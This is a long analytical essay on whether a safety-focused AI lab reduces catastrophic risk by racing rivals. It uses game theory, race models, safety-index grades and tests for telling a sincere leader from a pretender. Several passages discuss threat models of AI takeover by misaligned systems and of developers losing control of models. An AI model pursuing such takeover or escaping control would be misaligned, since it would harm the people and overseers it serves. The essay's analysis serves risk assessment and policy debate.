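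A lab's influence on its rivals can easily outweigh its own carefulness. If its share is one in four, cutting its own risk by a point lowers the total by a quarter of a point, while raising its rivals' risk by a point raises the total by three quarters of a point. The lab must therefore make its own system three points safer to offset each point of risk it adds by hurrying its rivals.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on alignment. This suggests that hurrying rivals adds a lot of risk. He gives no figure, but suppose an extra year lowers the risk by 10 points. In the first example, where rivals are certain to build, the lab would stop lowering the risk once it had hurried them by a little over five months. Whether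 Anthropic has hurried rivals that much is a question of evidence, but a leader who values an extra year so highly cannot also treat the acceleration effect as negligible.

A leader must also count the same events on both sides of the comparison. In the same essay, Amodei writes that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". If permanent rule by such a power is a catastrophe, as the imaginary American government reasonably holds, then $c$ must include the chance that a few people at the lab, or in its own government, use its AI to seize power. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence under full control could end democracy at home. If a leader counts tyranny in his rivals' risk but only accidents in his own, part of the care gap comes from his definitions.

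### Three labs that all tell the truth

Suppose that only three labs in the world can build the most advanced AI, and that the chance of catastrophe depends on how many of them do:

| Labs that build | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One | 30% |
| Two | 27% |
| Three | 25% |

In this example, one lab working alone is very dangerous, and each additional lab lowers the risk slightly, perhaps because the labs catch one another's mistakes. Three labs are building. Each chief executive correctly says that his company lowers the risk, because if it stopped, the other two would continue and the risk would rise from 25 to 27 percent. But if all three stopped, the risk would fall to 1 percent.

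The three statements can all be true even though the companies together add 24 points to the risk, because each leader is comparing the present with a world in which the other two companies carry on without theirs. Given that the other two are building, each company lowers the risk by 2 points.

The falling numbers are an assumption that favours the labs. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, competition among more firms raises the risk because the firms put more of their resources into speed. If the figures for none, one, two and three builders were 1, 20, 25 and 30 percent, every leader's claim to be lowering the risk would be false. Labs that cared only about preventing catastrophe would then drop out one after another until none was left.

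With the original figures, labs that care only about the risk can get stuck in either of two outcomes, because in each one no lab can lower the risk by changing course alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. If nobody is building, a lab that starts raises the risk from 1 to 30 percent, so nobody starts. If everybody is building, a lab that stops raises it from 25 to 27 percent, so nobody stops. The situations in between do not last. A lab building alone should stop, and if it doesn't, the others should join it. When two are building, the third should join.

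Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) mention an extreme form of the bad equilibrium in a footnote to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A company could release a system it considers worse than nothing because it expects that a rival would otherwise release an even worse one.

Which way a lab should go depends on what it expects of the others. Suppose its leader thinks that each rival will build with probability $p$, independently of the other. Building adds 29 points if neither rival builds, and removes 3 points if one does or 2 if both do. The expected change is

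$$29(1-p)^2 - 3 \times 2p(1-p) - 2p^2,$$

which is negative only if $p$ is above about 72 percent. The lab should therefore stay out if it thinks each rival has even a 30 percent chance of staying out. If the rivals will act together, for example because the same treaty binds both of them, the lab should build only if it is more than 93 percent sure that they will.

The threshold is high because wrongly deciding to build raises the risk by 29 points, while wrongly deciding to stay out raises it by 2 or 3. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that the worse a race between states is compared with mutual restraint, the less trust each side needs before restraint becomes its best choice. They conclude that even very imperfect inspections could make an agreement work.

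The replacement premise could also apply to a joint stop by the three labs, since a fourth lab might appear in a country outside the agreement. Suppose that lab would build alone, with the same 30 percent risk. The joint stop would still be safer than all three building, unless the chance of a fourth lab were above about 83 percent. A leader can therefore be nearly certain that his own company is replaceable without having good grounds to think the whole industry is.

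### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call the three labs' situation an assurance game, and sometimes a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Every lab prefers that all three hold back, and none wants to go ahead if it is confident that the others won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by going ahead whatever the others do, although they all end up worse off than if they had all held back.

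The same risk figures can produce either game. Suppose each lab also wants the money and prestige that come from building, and values that whole prize as much as avoiding 36 points of risk. The labs that build divide the prize equally, and each lab's score is its share minus the risk.

| What the other two labs do | Risk if this lab stays out | Risk if it builds | Score if it stays out | Score if it builds |
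|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 1 | 30 | −1 | 36 − 30 = +6 |
| One builds | 30 | 27 | −30 | 18 − 27 = −9 |
| Both build | 27 | 25 | −27 | 12 − 25 = −13 |

A lab that cares only about the risk builds if at least one of the others builds, and otherwise stays out. A lab that also wants the prize scores higher by building, whatever the others do. If all three labs also want the prize, they all build and score −13 each, although they would have scored −1 each if they had all stayed out.

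Journalists usually call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, for example, covers a petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories accept that competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone. That would also be true in an assurance game where every lab is building, so it does not show which game the labs are playing.

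The same goes for two remarks at Davos in January 2026. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause that every company and country joined. Amodei said that a slower pace would be better for the world, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The newsletter's editor, Shakeel Hashim, described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. But players in an assurance game would also welcome a joint stop. The games differ in whether a lab would be tempted to start again in secret once the others had really stopped. One lab can be in an assurance game while another is in a prisoner's dilemma, and Amodei's concern about enforcement suggests that he expects some other party to be tempted, whatever he would do himself.

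Which game two rivals, such as the United States and China, are playing depends partly on disputed facts about the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this with payoff tables. The first, which reflects the view of those who favour racing, is a prisoner's dilemma: each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, and if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then reduce the payoff when both race to 1, because a race makes several catastrophes more likely, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a lead might not bring lasting dominance over rivals who can steal or sabotage the technology. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, and the game becomes a stag hunt. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. Someone who is sure that the winner of the race will rule the world would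 order them differently.

Even firms that care only about profit need not be in a prisoner's dilemma, since a catastrophe would end their profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which racing and pacing are both stable when the danger is moderate, and only racing is stable when it is low.

The two games also need different remedies. In an assurance game, labs need reliable evidence that the others have stopped, and they can promise to stop if the others do without giving up anything they want to keep. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lab that trusted the others completely would still gain 7 points by building alone, so the agreement also needs a penalty. A fine worth 8 points would be enough, because building alone would then score −2, which is worse than the −1 for staying out. Labs would still build if they expected others to, so the fine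 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and they would still need reliable evidence that the others had stopped.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out benefits, although a leader may consistently accept some extra risk for their sake. The replacement premise weakens that reason for building, because if rivals would build the same technology at about the same time, patients would get most of the cures without his company. A leader can argue that others would build it if he stayed out, or that staying out would deprive humanity of the benefits, but the more certain he is of one claim, the less he can rely on the other.

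The formula also treats catastrophe as one event with one cause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI, a war to prevent a rival from getting it, a series of shocks that society cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Being careful helps with some of these more than others. Suppose the 30 percent risk from rivals consists of 20 points for takeover and 10 for a war over the race. A lab that halved the risk of takeover but could do nothing about the risk of war would still have a risk of 20 percent, the same as in the first example, even though its safety work was twice as good. There may also be no single decisive system, since the risks from several labs can add up, as in the airline comparison.

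The formula treats $a$ as a fixed number, but it depends on timing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the danger of training a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger that builds up each month a model of a given capability is in use. Going slower gives safety research more time before each advance, but it also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer. If monthly exposure were the only danger and safety research achieved nothing, going faster would reduce the risk and $a$ would be negative.

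The acceleration effect can also change over time. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones, but that it makes sense now. If he is right, a year of rushing added little risk then and adds much more now, so a lab's marginal risk can rise even if the lab is as careful as before.

Finally, errors in the inputs are likely to be correlated. Labs use similar methods, so a flaw in one lab's safeguards might be in all of them, especially if the others copied them. The care gap would then be smallest when it was needed most. The leader's errors may also point the same way. Someone who admires his company will tend to overrate its safety, its chance of being first and its influence on others, and to underrate its rivals' care and the hurry it causes. Suppose the leader in the first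 example is slightly wrong about every input. His lab's share is 20 percent rather than 25, and its risk is 22 percent rather than 20. The risk from rivals is 28 percent rather than 30, the hurry adds 5 points rather than 4, and the copying removes half a point rather than one. He believes his company lowers the risk by a quarter of a point, but it raises it by 2.4 points, from 28 percent to 30.4.

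## Checking whether someone less careful would build it anyway

Outsiders can check some of the inputs to that calculation. The replacement premise is the natural one to check first, because a lab's carefulness matters little if nobody else would have built the technology.

### How soon a rival would fill the gap

Many companies are trying to build it. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades nine leading developers. Five are American or American-owned, three are Chinese and one is French.

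The leading AI companies are close in capability. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly every general capability test, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 close behind. On some tests, Google's model beat models only weeks old by double digits. If companies can overtake one another that quickly, losing any one of them would probably delay the frontier by a few months at most.

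Chinese companies are only a little further back. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt, and a short gap suits their argument that a halt must be global. Their estimate also dates from late 2025, so it may be out of date. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also trail the best proprietary ones. But they easily beat the best models of a year or two earlier, according to the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*.

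If a leading AI developer stopped, there is good reason to doubt that a rival would soon fill the gap. Estimates of how far followers lag behind assume that there is a leader to follow. Followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff, study its products and learn from its example which approaches work. Without the leader they might slow down too, though nobody has measured by how much.

The gap might also widen soon. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own development, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. The fear is that these companies are approaching recursive self-improvement, where an AI system can train a more powerful successor by itself. Some people think this could happen as early as summer 2027. If one company got there well before the others, it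 could no longer say that the others would build the same thing at about the same time.

Finally, the premise is partly self-fulfilling. Scher and colleagues note that Musk has explained his participation by saying superintelligence would happen without him. If several companies are racing because each expects the others to build, the number of companies is weaker evidence for the premise than it looks, since some of them would not be racing if they expected the others to hold back.

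An observer could reasonably be 95 percent sure that others would build if one lab shut down today. That is below the 99 percent needed for the lab with a ten-point care gap and a one-in-four chance of building the decisive system. But it is enough if the lab is much more careful than its rivals or much more likely to be first. The claim that others would build anyway is much weaker if more actors stop. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China both stopped, without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would need a couple of years to catch up.

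### Whether the rival would be less careful

The institute's index is the broadest comparison of how careful the companies are. Seven experts graded them on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. With an A worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

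The care gap depends on which company would take the lab's place. If Anthropic closed and OpenAI built the decisive system instead, the difference in grades would be about a third of a letter. If xAI or DeepSeek built it, the difference would be much larger. Anyone who argues that a less careful company would otherwise build the system should therefore name the company.

But nobody knows how much a higher grade lowers the risk of catastrophe. The index rewards companies for steps such as publishing a safety framework and protecting whistleblowers, which may or may not prevent a disaster. eWeek also warns that the scores do not certify how safely any model behaves.

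Tests of the models support the view that the companies differ. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports stable, low risk scores in every area for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, but a sharp rise in the risk of losing control of xAI's Grok models. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the Center for AI Safety's safety ranking, ahead of the more capable Gemini 3 Pro. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave when they act as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

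These results are good evidence that some companies handle present dangers better than others. They are weaker evidence about dangers that depend on the weakest model available. The speaker at the San Diego workshop said that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model," because people who want to misuse AI will look for the model that is easiest to abuse. A terrorist whom Claude refuses can try another model. For these risks, a careful lab helps only if it takes customers away from careless labs or gets them to improve.

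The companies also differ less on the danger that most worries their leaders. In the index's existential safety category, no company got above a C−, and most got a D or lower. The reviewers acknowledged constructive attempts but called them "entirely inadequate". Amodei himself writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control, and that training them is "more an art than a science".

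### If nobody can control it

Some critics conclude that it does not matter who builds superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values and that developers are not on track to find out in time. If they are right, a careful lab and a careless one would both lose control, so the care gap would be close to zero.

An observer does not have to be certain of this for it to matter. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that nobody will know how to control the decisive system when someone builds it. In that case the risk is 90 percent whoever builds it. Otherwise it is 10 percent if the careful lab builds it and 30 percent if a rival does. The overall risk from the careful lab's system is then

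$$0.5 \times 90\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 50\%,$$

and the risk from a rival's is 60 percent. The careful lab is three times safer where care can help, but that gives it a care gap of only ten points. At a 90 percent chance that nobody can control the system, the gap falls to two points.

The same belief makes the acceleration effect more important. Suppose the lab's presence hurries everyone, raising the chance that nobody knows how to control the system from 50 to 60 percent. The risk from the careful lab's own system is now 58 percent, barely below the 60 percent that a careless rival would have caused without the hurry. The rival's risk has also risen, to 66 percent. A leader who thinks researchers haven't solved control but could with more time should therefore worry less about which company finishes first and more about how soon any of them does.

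Amodei disagrees with the strong version of the objection. He argues that people who think AI training inevitably produces power-seeking systems have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof. He thinks misalignment is a real risk, but not inevitable, or even probable from first principles. If he is right, careful training could reduce the risk.

A defender of the careful lab can also reply that, even if the pessimists are right, a lab that cannot control its system could recognise that and refuse to run it, which may be the most important kind of care. But the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, so an observer now has less reason to expect such a refusal from any of them. This reply is also hard to combine with the replacement premise. A leader who says that others would build the system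 within months can claim only that holding back would delay it by those months.

### How an extra competitor changes the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented one of the first formal models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

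Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is "enmity". A team with no enmity is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are $n$ teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth $s(1-e)$, so each extra win gains it $se$. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of $n$, and its AI is now more likely to fail in those cases, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

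$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu/(en)$ is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$, which rises with every team that joins.

When $\mu$ is 1, the gap between the most and least capable teams possible counts for as much as abandoning all precautions. The paper's formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

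| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in every row, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With $\mu$ at 10 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

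Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. The more a founder fears a rival's success, the more precautions his team will give up to prevent it. This is awkward for anyone who enters the race out of fear of who else might win. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He may be right, but in this model a strong belief like that helps make a race dangerous.

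The model has two limits for judging a safety-minded lab. All of its teams have the same motives, so it cannot represent a lab that cares more about safety than its rivals, and its teams cannot withdraw. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 0.5 race when $\mu$ is 0.2. Each chooses a safety level of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent, and each can expect a payoff of 0.15. If one team publicly withdrew, the other would have no reason to reduce safety, and the team that withdrew could expect a payoff of 0.5. With five teams, withdrawing gains almost nothing, because the other four keep racing.

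### What newer race models add

Later models give conflicting answers on whether extra competitors are harmful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that they are, as Armstrong and colleagues did. Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) finds the opposite. In his model, players compete in an activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes some unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. If Polborn is right, a lab that joins a race already under way does little harm by adding to the number of competitors.

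But in Polborn's model, all the players end up at the same level of activity, even if some want the prize less, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. A founder who entered this race because he was more careful than the others would end up behaving as they do.

Fear of a worse catastrophe may not slow anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because it would hit all of them. A player who holds back gives up the prize and is still exposed to whatever a rival deploys.

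In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) focus on what firms know and believe about each other. Two firms develop a technology, and each would rather stop once it becomes too dangerous, provided the other stops too. If each sees immediately when the other stops and knows the other is rational, both stop. But if each thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, both keep going until disaster strikes. A firm that would learn quickly of a rival's stop is also tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

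This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when they know nothing, because the two papers are about different kinds of knowledge. A team has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is nearly as capable, and a reason to stop if it knows the rival has stopped. A careful lab could therefore do less harm by being open about its pauses than by advertising how powerful its next model is.

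There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced in pairs and chose repeatedly between a safe and an unsafe option. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and once both players had chosen it, they tended to stick with it. The game was stylised and the players were not running companies, but the results suggest that a lab which takes the lead may make the others less careful, even if it is very careful itself.

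Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field is probably the best evidence that Anthropic has this effect, because he had good reason to leave it out. He describes six years of trying to manage the tension, "surely" with many mistakes. He thinks the race to the top also works without the lead, so a lab slightly behind the leaders should keep some of its influence and speed up the field less. Whether this would be better depends on how much influence the lab would lose, and nobody has published an estimate of that or of how many months Anthropic has taken off its rivals' schedules.

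### Whether rivals copy the good or the bad

Amodei has described one way the race to the top works. Anthropic has hired thousands of people, many of whom chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he says that after a few have done this, the other companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, and an outside research institute could not easily do the same, because the mechanism depends on competing for the same staff. So far the only evidence is his own account, which recruiters at rival companies could confirm or deny.

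The most visible example is the spread of safety frameworks, documents in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months with similarly structured documents. Meta and xAI now have them too. But governments also had an influence. The British government was asking companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and the index links the latest updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

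It is also easier for a developer to copy another's safety framework than to be as careful. The index found that frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there was limited evidence of how well these work in the long term.

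A newer example is the embedded evaluator, an outside inspector who works within a company with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else, and by November the company had begun working with them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Altman, Hassabis and Musk also said they supported Amodei's call to pace the frontier. Endorsing an idea is easy, though, and it is too early to know whether rivals will give inspectors the same access.

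Companies may also copy each other in weakening their safety commitments. A clause in Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to build something dangerous without equivalent ones. By 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar clauses, and Google DeepMind was making some of its precautions conditional on others adopting them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the retreat from pause pledges as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Some of the companies had cited their competitors as the reason for retreating.

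Rivals might have dropped their pledges because Anthropic had done so, or because all of them faced the same competition, and it is hard to tell which. The same doubt applies to the spread of frameworks. A leader who credits his company's example when rivals adopt a safeguard, but blames the market when they abandon one, needs evidence for the distinction. Timing, internal documents and accounts from people who changed jobs could provide it. Public information now suggests that written commitments have spread widely, and that the most demanding one, the promise to stop, has become weaker at the companies that made it.

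### Several founders who each thought themselves the careful one

Anthropic's leaders were not the first to think the world needed a more responsible AI company. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI and Google. If each new company's founders think the existing companies are not careful enough, their attempts to build a careful one can keep adding competitors.

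The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a reason to expect someone to build it anyway, which they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people share a goal, each can take some action alone, and each has to guess whether the action would help. The action happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea, so the most optimistic person decides.

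Suppose that ten groups consider founding a safety-minded lab, and that in fact another lab would raise the risk by 3 points. Each group makes an honest estimate with a random error that has a standard deviation of 3 points. Each then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its lab would lower the risk. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one group does so is

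$$1 - 0.84^{10} \approx 82\%.$$

The founders of the resulting lab would be wrong despite being sincere and well informed. The most optimistic of ten such estimates is on average about 4.6 points too favourable, so a founder who may have been the most optimistic of ten should not trust his estimate unless it shows a reduction in risk of at least that much. He should also ask why the others decided against it. Founders read the same arguments and talk to the same people, so their errors probably overlap. This makes it less likely that one of them is badly wrong alone, but more likely that they are all wrong together.

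Overconfidence makes the problem worse. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88 percent of American drivers placed themselves in the safer half of their group. Founders have more to gain than drivers from thinking themselves careful, because it helps them recruit staff, raise money and ease their consciences. They also see their own company's precautions firsthand, but learn about their rivals' precautions mostly through accidents.

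Even so, several leaders who each claim to be the careful one may not be contradicting each other. It depends on what they mean:

- **The most careful of all.** At most one of them can be right, unless there is a tie.
- **More careful than their rivals on average.** Most of them can be right, but not all. If four labs' systems carry risks of 10, 12, 14 and 50 percent, the first three are each safer than the average of the other three.
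- **More careful than whoever would replace them.** All of them can be right, if the likely replacement in each case is a careless newcomer.
- **More careful than the companies that existed when they started.** All of them can be right, but then each new company should be safer than the ones before it. xAI, the newest of the three, failed the index, whose reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

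All of them can also be right that their own company lowers the risk given that the others are building, as in the example of the three labs, and the race can still be a disaster. The leaders may also measure care differently. One who fears an AI takeover and one who fears that a few people will use AI to seize power could each have the safest company by his own standard.

The evidence on each premise is as follows.

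| Premise | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| If one lab stopped, others would soon build the same thing | Many capable companies, close together; China perhaps six months behind | Followers may depend on the leader; self-improving AI could widen the gap | High for one lab, low for the United States and China together |
| The replacement would be less careful | Grades from the Future of Life Institute; tests of models | No company above C− on existential safety; perhaps nobody can control the result | Moderate for present dangers, low for superintelligence |
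| The lab's presence hurries its rivals | Amodei's admission; the model by Armstrong and colleagues | Polborn's finding that extra players reduce recklessness | High that it happens, very low about how much |
| Rivals copy the lab's safeguards | The spread of frameworks; support for pacing | Weaker pause pledges at four companies; pressure from governments | Moderate that some copying happens, low that it outweighs the hurry |
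| Leaders judge their own care accurately | Anthropic's grade is the highest | The unilateralist's curse; xAI's failing grade | Low |

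## Choosing conduct that would tell belief from pretext

The evidence on whether a careful lab lowers the risk is inconclusive enough that a well-informed person could honestly believe it does, and someone who builds AI for money or fame could pretend to. Because nobody can observe a chief executive's beliefs directly, an observer has to work out which actions a sincere believer would take and a pretender would not.

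AI leaders' stated reason for building, that someone less careful would otherwise do it, is a pretext if they would keep building just the same without that reason. Leaders can truly fear AI and still use this safety argument as a pretext, if the fear is not why they build.

### Why racing and warning are weak evidence

A leader who accepts the replacement premise will usually think that his company does the most good at or near the front, so he will raise billions, hire quickly and release one model after another. A leader who wants to be rich will do the same. A lab's speed therefore doesn't prove that its talk of safety is false, though critics often cite it as proof.

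Warnings are only slightly better evidence. A believer warns the public so that people will prepare and governments will act, but a pretender may warn because it makes his product sound powerful, attracts idealistic staff and gives him a say in writing the rules. In the Bloomberg documentary, Emily Chang told Amodei that some people regard his predictions of job losses as "doom marketing". He replied that this accusation was itself cheap marketing, and that he proposes remedies whenever he discusses the problem. He may well be right, but a clever pretender would give the same answer.

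A warning is better evidence of belief if it would drive away the speaker's customers. A chief executive who says that AI in general might end civilisation loses few customers. If he said that his company's newest model was too unreliable for the work most customers buy it for, he would lose many, and someone pretending to be worried would have little reason to say it.

### Measuring how much an action tells

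Statisticians compare two explanations of the same evidence with a likelihood ratio. Here it is the chance that a sincere leader would act in a certain way, divided by the chance that a pretender would:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{conduct} \mid \text{sincere})}{P(\text{conduct} \mid \text{pretext})}$$

By Bayes' theorem, the observer should multiply the odds he gave before seeing the conduct by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves his odds unchanged. Conduct is diagnostic if its ratio is clearly above 1. There is no exact cut-off, but a ratio of 5 takes him from even odds to a probability of 83 percent, while a ratio of 1.1 takes him only to 52 percent.

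The following chances are invented to show the method.

| Conduct | Chance if sincere | Chance if pretext | Ratio if he does it | Ratio if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the public | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.5 |
| Backs rules that bind everyone, at a cost to his own company | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Slows down when ahead | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.56 |

An observer who starts from even odds and sees all three can multiply the ratios if the actions are independent:

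$$1.125 \times 1.75 \times 5 \approx 9.8$$

Odds of 9.8 to 1 mean a probability of about 91 percent that the leader is sincere. More than half of the evidence comes from the leader slowing down. If the leader warns and backs the rules but does not slow down, the combined ratio is 1.125 × 1.75 × 0.56, or about 1.1, and the observer is almost back at even odds.

The second number in each row is the hardest to estimate, because a successful pretender looks like a believer and so isn't counted as a pretender. If pretenders who are ahead slow down 20 percent of the time instead of 10, the combined ratio falls from 9.8 to 4.9.

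Multiplying also assumes that the actions are independent among sincere leaders and among pretenders, so that knowing a pretender has warned the public doesn't help predict whether he will slow down. This is unlikely to be true, because some pretenders will have decided that a reputation for caution is good for business and will do whatever builds it.

Suppose that one pretender in five is like this. He always warns, backs the rules 80 percent of the time and slows down 50 percent of the time. The other four never slow down, back the rules 30 percent of the time and warn 75 percent of the time. The averages for pretenders are the same as before, but the chance that a pretender does all three things has risen from 3.2 percent to

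$$0.2 \times 1 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 8\%.$$

The chance that a sincere leader does all three is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 31.5 percent. The ratio is therefore 3.9, not 9.8, and the observer should be about 80 percent confident.

Sincere leaders' actions probably go together too, which raises the ratio again. In the extreme case, every leader who slows down also warns and backs the rules, whether he is sincere or not. Half of the sincere leaders and a tenth of the pretenders then do all three, so the ratio is 5, the same as for slowing down alone. An observer should therefore rely mostly on the single most telling action rather than add up a long list of safety gestures.

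Slowing down is good evidence of belief because a pretender gives up something he wants and gets little in return, while a believer also gets a lower chance of catastrophe, which he values. But a promise to slow down is weak evidence if the leader doesn't expect to have to keep it. If a joint stop would cost his company $200 billion and he thinks there is a 1 percent chance of one, promising to take part costs him only $2 billion on average, and he gets the good publicity immediately. The same promise is much better evidence when governments are close to an agreement.

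### Six tests

Each test below needs an innocent explanation beside it, because a sincere leader can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with pretence.

| Test | What a sincere believer would do | What a pretext would look like | Innocent explanation for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a joint stop | State the terms on which he would stop, and work to bring them about | Praise the idea and find a fault in every actual proposal | He wants AI's benefits, or doubts that inspections would catch cheats |
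| Backing binding rules and verification | Support rules that hurt his own company, and let inspectors in first | Support rules that mostly hurt smaller rivals, and lobby against the rest | The bill is badly drafted, or exempts the rivals he fears |
| Spending a lead on caution | Delay or slow down when careless rivals are well behind | Use the lead only to get further ahead | The lead is shorter than it looks, or he is saving it for more dangerous models |
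| Naming in advance what would make the lab stop | Publish conditions that outsiders can check, and keep to them | Keep the conditions vague, or loosen them as they come close | New evidence shows that the old condition was a poor guide to danger |
| Reacting when the less careful rival falls behind or catches up on safety | Slow down, or explain why the reason for building still holds | Find a new rival and carry on at the same speed | Another careless rival really is close |
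| Tracking whether the lab's entry sped up the race | Look for the harm, publish what he finds and say how much would be too much | Count only the safeguards that rivals copied | Rivals' schedules are secret, and the effect is hard to measure |

A leader whose only reason for building is a less careful rival should welcome a joint stop, because it stops the rival too. Even the three labs that each truthfully claim to lower the risk by building would all be safer if none of them built. Supporting a joint stop in an interview is weak evidence while nobody is offering one. It is stronger evidence if the leader says how many countries would have to join, what inspectors would inspect and how long the halt would last, because observers can then see whether he stops when somebody meets those terms. A leader who says he doubts inspections should be able to describe an inspection that would satisfy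 him.

When a leader supports binding rules, the observer should ask which companies the rules would burden most. A licence that costs every developer $50 million a year might ruin a start-up but would barely affect a company worth a trillion dollars, so a cynical leader of a large lab might support it to keep challengers out. A limit on the largest training runs would burden the leading labs most. Lobbying budgets are better evidence of a leader's position than speeches, and the observer should include what trade associations do with the company's money. A leader can oppose one bill and still be consistent if they were supporting a workable alternative at the same time.

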